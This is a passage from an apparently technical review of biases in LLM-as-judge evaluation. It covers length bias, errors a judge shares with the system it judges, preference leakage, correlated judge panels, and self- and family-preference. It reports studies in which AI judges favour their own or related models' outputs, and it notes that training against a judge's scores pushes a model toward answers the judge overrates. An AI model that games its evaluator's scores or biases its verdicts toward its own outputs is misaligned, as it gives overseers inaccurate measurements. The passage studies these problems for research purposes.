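Longer answers often win, and Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that this is mainly because they contain more information. In their tests, an answer pasted three times lost to the original, as did one padded with unrelated details, but an answer written in response to a request to be comprehensive won.

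This shows that GPT-4 was not simply counting words, but it does not show that GPT-4 rewarded only useful information. Three of the five judges preferred Soumik's expanded answers, which stayed on topic but added no facts. A judge may penalise repetition and irrelevance but still reward elaboration that adds no information.

A length adjustment cannot distinguish padding from useful additions. Suppose one prompt pads a support chatbot's answers with pleasantries, while another adds repair steps that the old answers left out. Both add 100 words and win 65% of comparisons, and the link between length and winning is equally strong in both cases. Because the lengths and verdicts are the same, the regression reduces both win rates to about 50%. That is right for the first prompt, but for the second it removes the benefit the company was trying to produce. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that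 their method assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length. Li and colleagues give worked reasoning as an example of content that can make an answer both longer and better.

The way a benchmark adjusts for answer length can decide which model ranks higher. HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria, has a version that deducts points for every character beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores on the hard questions of 25.3 for KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers averaged about 1,700. Undoing the adjustment gives roughly 42 and 39, which puts KMed-31B ahead. The penalty is 7.8 points per 1,000 characters on these questions but only 2.9 on the benchmark's professional questions. A longer answer can legitimately meet more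 of the criteria, so the ranking depends on how much a reader's time is worth compared with an extra relevant fact.

Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids extrapolation but still gives no credit for useful additions that make an answer longer. Zarei and colleagues had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. After that, the longer summary won 57% of decided comparisons, down from 74%. Revising to a target length makes sense for summaries, where a length limit is often part of the task, but it would change the treatment when a prompt's purpose is to add missing steps.

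A study can also add a third arm, in which the old prompt also tells the chatbot to write answers about as long as the new ones. If the new prompt beats the old one but not this longer version, its advantage probably comes from length or from content that any request for detail would produce. In AlpacaEval, adding one sentence to the prompt won 64% of comparisons, so a new prompt with the same score would have done no better than that sentence. Users would still have to say whether the extra detail is worth reading.

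## Errors the judge shares with the system it judges

A judge that ignores length and style can still accept a wrong answer because it makes the same factual error. Suppose a company's support chatbot tells customers to reset their router with a button that newer routers don't have. If the judge was trained on the same outdated manuals, it will mark the problem as solved.

A judge and the system it judges have shared error when they make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Shared error is different from low accuracy. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give the example of two models that are wrong on 10% and 5% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.5% of cases, but with the same error rates they could both be wrong on up to 5%. A very accurate judge can therefore be a poor judge of a particular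 system if that system makes the same few mistakes.

Shared error also differs from favouritism, such as self-preference, where the score depends on who wrote the answer. A judge with a shared error accepts the same wrong answer from anyone, so hiding the author doesn't help, but giving the judge a correct answer key usually would.

### How a shared error changes the score

In the simplest case, the judge answers each question itself and marks the model's answer as correct if the two match. When both are wrong in the same way, the judge gives credit that the model has not earned. When the judge is wrong and the model is right, the judge withholds credit that the model has earned. All its other marks are correct, so

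judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of 1,000 questions and the model on 60%, and both are wrong on 160.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Judge wrong | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge gets 200 of the same questions wrong, unrelated errors would coincide on only about 80 questions. Suppose they coincide on 160 instead, and the judge and the model give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge then marks 96 wrong answers as correct. It also accepts 560 of the model's 600 correct answers, rejecting the 40 where the judge itself is wrong. The judged accuracy is 65.6%, although the true accuracy is 60%.

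Score inflation doesn't distort a comparison if it is the same in both arms. But suppose a second model is also 60% accurate and also wrong on 160 of the questions that the judge gets wrong. If the first model gives the judge's wrong answer on 90% of its 160 questions and the second does so on 40%, the judge will score their accuracy at 70.4% and 62.4%, an 8-point difference between two equally accurate models.

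The judge's sensitivity is 93% for both models, but its specificity is 64% for the first and 84% for the second. Shared error is a form of arm-dependent error. A treatment can produce a false gain by making the system's mistakes more like the judge's without making them less frequent.

If the questions were yes-or-no, two wrong answers would always match, so the judge would mark all 160 shared mistakes as correct and report 72% for both models. Many clinical outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether a patient had a heart attack.

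### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

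Random choice is a weak baseline for this agreement, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. Whether a tempting option or a shared gap in training leads the judge and the model to the same wrong answer, the judge will mark that answer correct.

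Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. Five small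 open models were right only about two thirds of the time, but the correlation between their errors was lower, at 0.20.

Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of the high correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that picks the better answer appears to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three judges with unrelated errors each appeared to be wrong 8% of the time, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few bad labels make little difference. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) avoided the second version of RewardBench, which Hossain and colleagues used, because AI models had supplied some of its labels.

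A judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted score and write no explanation. They took 84 of the most confident errors made by one such model, Jev, and gave the same cases to three ordinary language models. The three models gave Jev's wrong score in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from how often they gave that score in similar cases. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The human raters had disagreed on most of the 84 cases, so some of these errors are debatable.

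Choosing a judge from a different model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true claims from false ones using the internal activity of 15 open models. The errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Their formula shows why. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation,

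P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example with 1,000 questions, the error rates are 20% and 40% and the correlation is about 0.41. Lowering the correlation by 0.1 would reduce the joint errors from 16% to 14% of questions. A more accurate judge could easily achieve the same reduction.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

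### Higher scores for similar models

Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when they differed from its own.

Shared errors can hide much of an improvement. Suppose the company in the example replaces its 60% accurate model with one that is 90% accurate, while the judge stays at 80%. The new model is right on 120 of the 200 questions that the judge gets wrong, and it repeats the judge's wrong answer on 60 of the other 80. Its judged accuracy is 84%, so the measured gain is 18.4 points, although the real gain is 30.

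Most AI judges read an answer and decide whether it seems right, rather than mechanically comparing it with their own, and a good explanation may change the verdict. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested judges of this kind. Nine judges, given no answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions. The researchers also gave every model the same questions in multiple-choice form to calculate its accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The similarity measure works like kappa and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

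All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because good models and good judges are similar in that both tend to give correct answers. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and tended to be weaker for larger judges.

In one case, the judge reversed the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Both judged scores are also far too high. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers, so shared errors are probably only part of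 the explanation. Related models may also write in a similar style, and this experiment can't separate the effect of a preference for that style from the effect of shared errors.

### Judges related to the source of the training data

A model can also become more like its judge through training. Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by an existing one. If that existing model or a related one then acts as the judge, the student may score well because it has learned the judge's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

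The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the three students against one another. The researchers calculated a leakage score from how much better each student did when its own teacher was the judge than when the other student's teacher was. When two students are about equal overall, a score of 20% means that a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other.

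For students based on Mistral, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, and 16.4% with Llama and Gemini. A company deciding whether to buy training data from GPT-4o or Gemini could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used as the judge. With GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers, the score was −0.1%. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's, in which case even a judge from another company would not be neutral.

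The effect shrank as the relationship between judge and student became more distant. A student that learned from an earlier student of the judge still scored 19% to 22%. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was another model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when it was from an older series by the same company. The effect also depended on the type of training. It was 23.6% when the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between answers that the student had written.

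The judges identified their own students' answers at roughly chance level or worse, so deliberate favoritism is not needed to explain the result. A small text classifier could identify which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage therefore seems to come partly from a style preference of the kind described in the previous section, with the student having learned to write in the style the judge prefers. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

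The leakage score measures how far two judges disagree, so it can't show which is closer to the truth. On a separate set of comparisons with human labels, GPT-4 tended to favour models trained on its own output (its "students"). Its error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when the other answer should have won than when its student's answer should have. An adjustment based on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but warning the judge did not reduce it.

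### Why a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests

Researchers often use several judges and take a majority vote, hoping that one judge's mistakes will be outvoted by the others. This works well if the mistakes are unrelated. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average verdict is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

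Five judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

The table shows four panels of judges. Kohli's panel classified how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The three panels from Hossain and colleagues all judged the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

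| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 71% |
| Same study: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93% |
| Same study: six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 92% |

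Every panel was more accurate than its average member, so a panel is a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't know which judge is best. But Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, which was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other sets of questions it did worse. The effective number is a poor guide to accuracy, since the panel of eleven had the highest effective number but was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

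Agreement within the panel is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges tend to make the same errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimated that a panel of people would count as four to six independent judges, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a misconception common to most people would have counted as correct.

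A panel of repeated runs of one model is a worse judge than a panel of several different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated runs of the same model. For one small model, increasing the panel from one run to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Even the average correlation does not determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Kahan and colleagues' three independent assessors, each wrong 10% of the time, had a combined error rate of 2.8%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the combined rate could be anywhere from 6% to 14%, depending on how often all three were wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, though this was only 17 problems. The rate expected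 from the correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%. Voting could not have solved the problems that all the models failed, because none of them gave the right answer.

In other cases, some models give the right answer but the others outvote them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

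Panels can also make a treatment effect look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 answer pairs. In one category of questions, counting the 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, but counting each pair once did so in only 52%. One answer in each pair was better, so the extra results were not false alarms. But if a company compared two equally good prompts with the same correlation between votes, counting each vote separately would give a significant difference about a quarter of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Counting each pair once fixes this problem, but it does not remove errors that the judges share. If all ten prefer the same wrong answers, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

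Teams can look for judges that make different errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared text patterns in 38 models' answers and used them to choose panels of five. The more varied panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. Weighting the votes helped less. Kohli found that standard methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with human labels to guide the weights.

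Judges may also err together because they rely on the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three AI models on deciding the outcomes of real events so that bets could be settled. Having the models vote raised accuracy by 1 percentage point, but it would have raised it by about 9 if their errors had been independent. The models typically failed together because the documents they had found were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. A fourth model reading the same documents would probably not have helped much.

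### Agreement between judges and models' descriptions of themselves

Shared tendencies could also affect judgments that have no answer key, such as whether a chatbot is helpful or cautious. Contreras gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and compared their answers with ratings of what they wrote. People and a panel of three AI judges rated the same five traits, and no AI judge rated models from its own company.

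The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness on the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Responsiveness covers behaviour such as adapting to the user and engaging with the question, roughly what people expect of a good assistant. The difference remained after adjustments for length and formatting. A developer who checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone would conclude that it measures this trait fairly well, but the human ratings suggest that it hardly does.

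One possible explanation is that training gives many models a similar idea of a good assistant, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. The evidence is thin, with a P value of 0.04 before any correction for testing several traits, and Contreras calls the pattern "suggestive, not established". On the other four traits, the models' descriptions were not clearly related to the judges' ratings. People and AI judges agreed fairly well about responsiveness, with a correlation of 0.59, so the judges were not simply repeating what the models said about themselves.

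### An AI triage tool and a related judge

The same problem could arise in medicine if the treatment is an AI system. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns emergency patients to triage by nurses or by an AI tool, and the trial counts the heart attacks each misses. The tool is very good at recognising typical heart attacks, with chest pain, but often misses atypical ones, where the patient may only feel sick or tired. A related model then reads the patients' later records and decides who had a heart attack. It recognises every typical case but only 20% of atypical ones.

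| | Nurses | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Typical heart attacks missed at triage | 15 | 5 |
| Atypical heart attacks missed at triage | 15 | 35 |
| All missed heart attacks | 30 | 40 |
| Missed heart attacks that the judge counts | 18 | 12 |

The tool increases the number of missed heart attacks by a third, but the judge's results show a decrease of a third. The judge detects 60% of the misses in the nurses' arm but only 30% in the tool's arm, because the tool's misses are mostly of the kind that the judge also misses. Blinding would not prevent this error.

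The tool could make matters worse by changing the records. If it rates a patient as low-risk, staff may not order the blood test that would show damage to the heart, and may write "indigestion" in the notes. A judge unrelated to the tool might recognise more of the atypical cases that the records describe properly, but neither it nor a panel of cardiologists could know what the missing test would have shown.

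A drug does not diagnose anyone, so it cannot share the judge's errors about what a heart attack looks like. Suppose the patients on placebo have 160 typical and 40 atypical heart attacks, and a drug prevents a quarter of each kind. The same judge counts 168 heart attacks on placebo and 126 on the drug. It misses many cases, but its ratio of 0.75 is correct. A drug could still make the judge's error rate differ between arms if its effect on the body changed the proportion of atypical cases. DELIVER, PARADISE-MI and EUCLID all tested drugs, so the close match between the AI and committee hazard ratios in those trials is weak evidence that an AI judge would be safe in a trial of an AI tool.

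## Whether judges favour their own outputs

A judge may also score an answer higher because it wrote that answer. This self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may rank its own answers first for other reasons. Its answers may be better, or it may make more mistakes on questions it finds hard.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions. Its own answer is better on 60 of them, and it picks that answer on 57. On the other 40, where its own answer is worse, it still picks it 16 times. In total it picks its own answer 73 times and the other model's 27 times, a gap of 46 points. A perfect judge would have picked its own answer 60 times, so the excess is only 13 picks. If researchers then replace its 40 worse answers with equally poor ones from a third model, and the judge picks 14 of those, most of its 16 mistaken picks had nothing to do with who wrote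 the answer.

### Raw differences in scores

*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) compared the scores that models gave their own news summaries with those they gave other models' summaries. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, which suggested that recognition might cause the preference. A commenter on an online forum offered a simpler explanation. Judging an answer partly means answering the question again, and two runs of the same model will tend to agree, as would one person on two different days.

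In *League of LLMs* (2025), three OpenAI models gave answers from their own family an average score of 79.9 and other answers 70.9. For two DeepSeek models, the gap was less than one point. The OpenAI models may have favoured their own family, but the raw difference in scores may also reflect better answers from that family.

### Comparison with a reference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three other AI models judge the same pairs of answers and used their combined verdict as the reference. They called the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge:

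DBG = P(judge picks its own answer) − P(reference picks that answer)

Qwen2.5-72B, if anything, underrated its own answers when judging them against Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of comparisons with Qwen as the judge, but 54.5% under the reference. They won 50.0% with Llama as the judge, so comparing only the two judges would suggest a slight self-preference in Qwen.

DBG scores were much higher for small models. The smallest version of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, while the version with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. But the score isolates bias only if a judge with no preference for its own answers would match the reference, and a judge that picks at random would not. If its answers deserved to win 5% of comparisons, it would still pick them half the time and score 45 points. The reference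 also agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs, so a score of two or three points could come from errors in the reference.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the reference. Trained raters scored 5,364 answers from nine models, and the researchers fitted a regression to the scores that the same nine models gave as judges. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, it has the form

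judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model from its family did. The terms a and β differ between judges, so a judge that is lenient towards every model does not count as biased. The self-preference, γ, was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.9 and 1. A difference of that size is enough to reverse the order of two leading models with nearly equal scores. Noise in the human ratings could inflate γ, because the regression would then remove only part of a real difference in quality.

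### Comparison with equally wrong answers

The judge's mistakes on hard questions need a separate control. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same rival, and measured again. Their Evaluator Quality Baseline counts only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

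They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remainder was not statistically significant in about half of the tests, and it was zero or negative in 44%. The table gives some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

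| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's inferior answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice exam | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

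The smallest Qwen model, which had the very high DBG score, was essentially choosing at random. Among the Qwen models, the link between size and self-preference reversed. On general instructions, the three smallest showed no self-preference after the control, while among the larger ones it increased with size. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own, although the original experiment had made it a standard example of self-preference.

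The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. If the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries were better than the originals, the judge was right to vote for them more often. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar overall success rates, and that using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge gave similar results. These findings are reassuring for mathematics and exams, but less so for summaries, where an AI model decided which summary was worse. Some of the larger differences are based on few cases, such as 58 for Llama on the exam.

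The 89.6% still distorts a study that compares models, because it includes errors the judge shares with its own model. In the example with 100 questions, the judge's own model still gets 73% of the votes instead of 60%, even though authorship explains only about two of the extra votes. The control helps explain the error but does not remove it from the result.

### Twenty models compared on equally good answers

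In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 models favour their own answers over others of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each model's answers to 100 requests on a scale of 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, each model also judged pairs of other models' answers, one of which the researchers had designated in advance. They measured bias as the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own answer, minus the share of baseline comparisons in which it chose the designated one.

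| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. The quality of a model's answers did not predict its bias. Its skill as a judge did not predict it either, since all six models in the table picked the better of two clearly unequal answers between 81% and 87% of the time. The company that made a model is also a poor predictor of its bias, as the two DeepSeek models show.

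The direction of these biases is more certain than their cause. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. If these two models undervalue something that LongCat's answers do well, LongCat could have a good reason to prefer its own answers. The baseline corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but it cannot remove a general preference, such as one for long answers in a judge that writes long answers. The designated answer is no more likely than its rival to be the longer one, so this preference raises only the judge's votes for its own answers. Yang and colleagues also did not separate self-preference from preference for related models.

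### Answers labelled with an author

In most of these experiments, the judge had to try to infer authorship from the text. Chae and colleagues tested what happens when the judge is told. Each of their ten models chose sets of 20 story ideas from the same list of 200 fixed sentences, so a judge could not recognise a model by its writing style.

Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others on the seven-point scale, and a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out the two judges that hardly varied their scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges may still have been biased, with positive and negative biases cancelling out in the average. When the analysis allowed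 the effect to differ between all ten judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points.

The researchers then paired sets that a judge had rated about equally and presented each set once as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, by an average of 0.43 points, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label.

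The effect was smaller for full research proposals, at 0.20 points on the ten-point overall rating. The "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. Real model names may also affect scores. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, perhaps because of the models' reputations.

An evaluation can accidentally reveal which system wrote an answer. If a company asks a model to compare "your previous answer" with a new one from another system, the wording alone could produce a difference between the arms.

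### Preference within a model family

A company may use a larger or newer model from the same family as its chatbot's model as the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models on 9,312 comparisons of answers from those families. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from another model in its family.

The obvious measure is how much more a judge supports its own family than the others. On that measure Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none. But the measure almost exactly followed the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

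family preference = support from the related judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other judges. Yi's won 49.7% under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points, although Yi's weaker answers kept its win rate below 50% even under its own judge. Across the four families, this preference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce it.

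Part of the preference may come from familiarity. Related models' text was more predictable to the judges, which gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%, although predictable text may also be better in ways that the judge favours.

Other results are less consistent. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison and found a preference of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but −2.8 for Qwen. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures personality traits in models' answers, replacing a Gemini judge with a Claude one slightly lowered the Gemini models' trait scores and raised the Claude models', relative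 to GPT models. Family preference seems common, but a particular judge may not have it.

### The effect on a study

When only one arm uses the judge's own model or a related one, any preference the judge has for or against that model's outputs biases the estimated effect. Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its chatbot's model with the model it uses as the judge. Of 500 comparisons, the judge correctly decides 200, 100 for each side, and in the other 300 the two answers are equally good. The new model's true win rate is therefore 50%. If the judge picks its own model's answer in 65% of the equal pairs, the new model wins 295 comparisons, or 59%. If it does so in only 35%, the new model wins 205, or 41%. Because the judge may be biased against its own model, the company cannot treat its result as an upper limit on the benefit.

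Self-preference is a smaller problem when both arms use the judge's own model and differ only in their prompts, because any preference then applies to both. But it may not cancel completely if the judge scores familiar text higher, since an arm whose prompt makes the chatbot write in an unusual style could benefit less.

### What the usual remedies leave uncorrected

The most common remedy is to use a judge from a company that made neither model. This removes direct self-preference and most family preference, but the new judge may still make the same errors as one arm's model or prefer its style. One arm's model may also have been trained on the new judge's answers, as in the experiments on preference leakage.

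Another option is a panel with one judge from each arm's model family. The biases cancel if both judges favour their own side equally, but they push the result in the same direction if one judge favours its own answers and the other disfavours its own. For example, the estimates of Yang and colleagues imply that LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would both tend to favour LongCat's answers. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, panels with one judge related to one of the two competing models gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

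Hiding the author's name is easy and removes the effect of labels, but it doesn't remove any preference based on the text itself. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the judges saw the answers labelled only as A and B, and most were still biased.

Researchers can also disguise the text. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which lowered the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting can remove part of what the study is testing, such as clearer explanations, and a judge may prefer the rewriting model's style.

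Changes to the judge's instructions have had mixed results. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce self-preference and seemed to increase it in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of each judge's five choices as its verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. The method would not change the verdict of a judge that favours its own kind of answer on all five criteria.

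Giving a judge the correct answer leaves it less room to favour its own outputs. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had judges check short answers against a key. Among answers that did not match the key word for word, they counted how often a model accepted its own answer when six other judges all rejected it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in less than 1% for three other models. The count leaves out mistakes that any of the other judges also made, so it may understate the problem. Many of the qualities that companies use AI judges to assess, such as whether an explanation is helpful, also have no answer key.

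## Training a system to score well with its judge

When a judge's scores are used to train a model, the judge's mistakes affect the treatment as well as the measurement. Training pushes the model toward answers that score highly, including those the judge overrates. So even a judge with no preference for any author, length or style can become a poor measure of a model trained on its scores.

### How human comparisons become a reward

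To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer in each pair a person (or sometimes another AI model) prefers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way of turning these choices into scores. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

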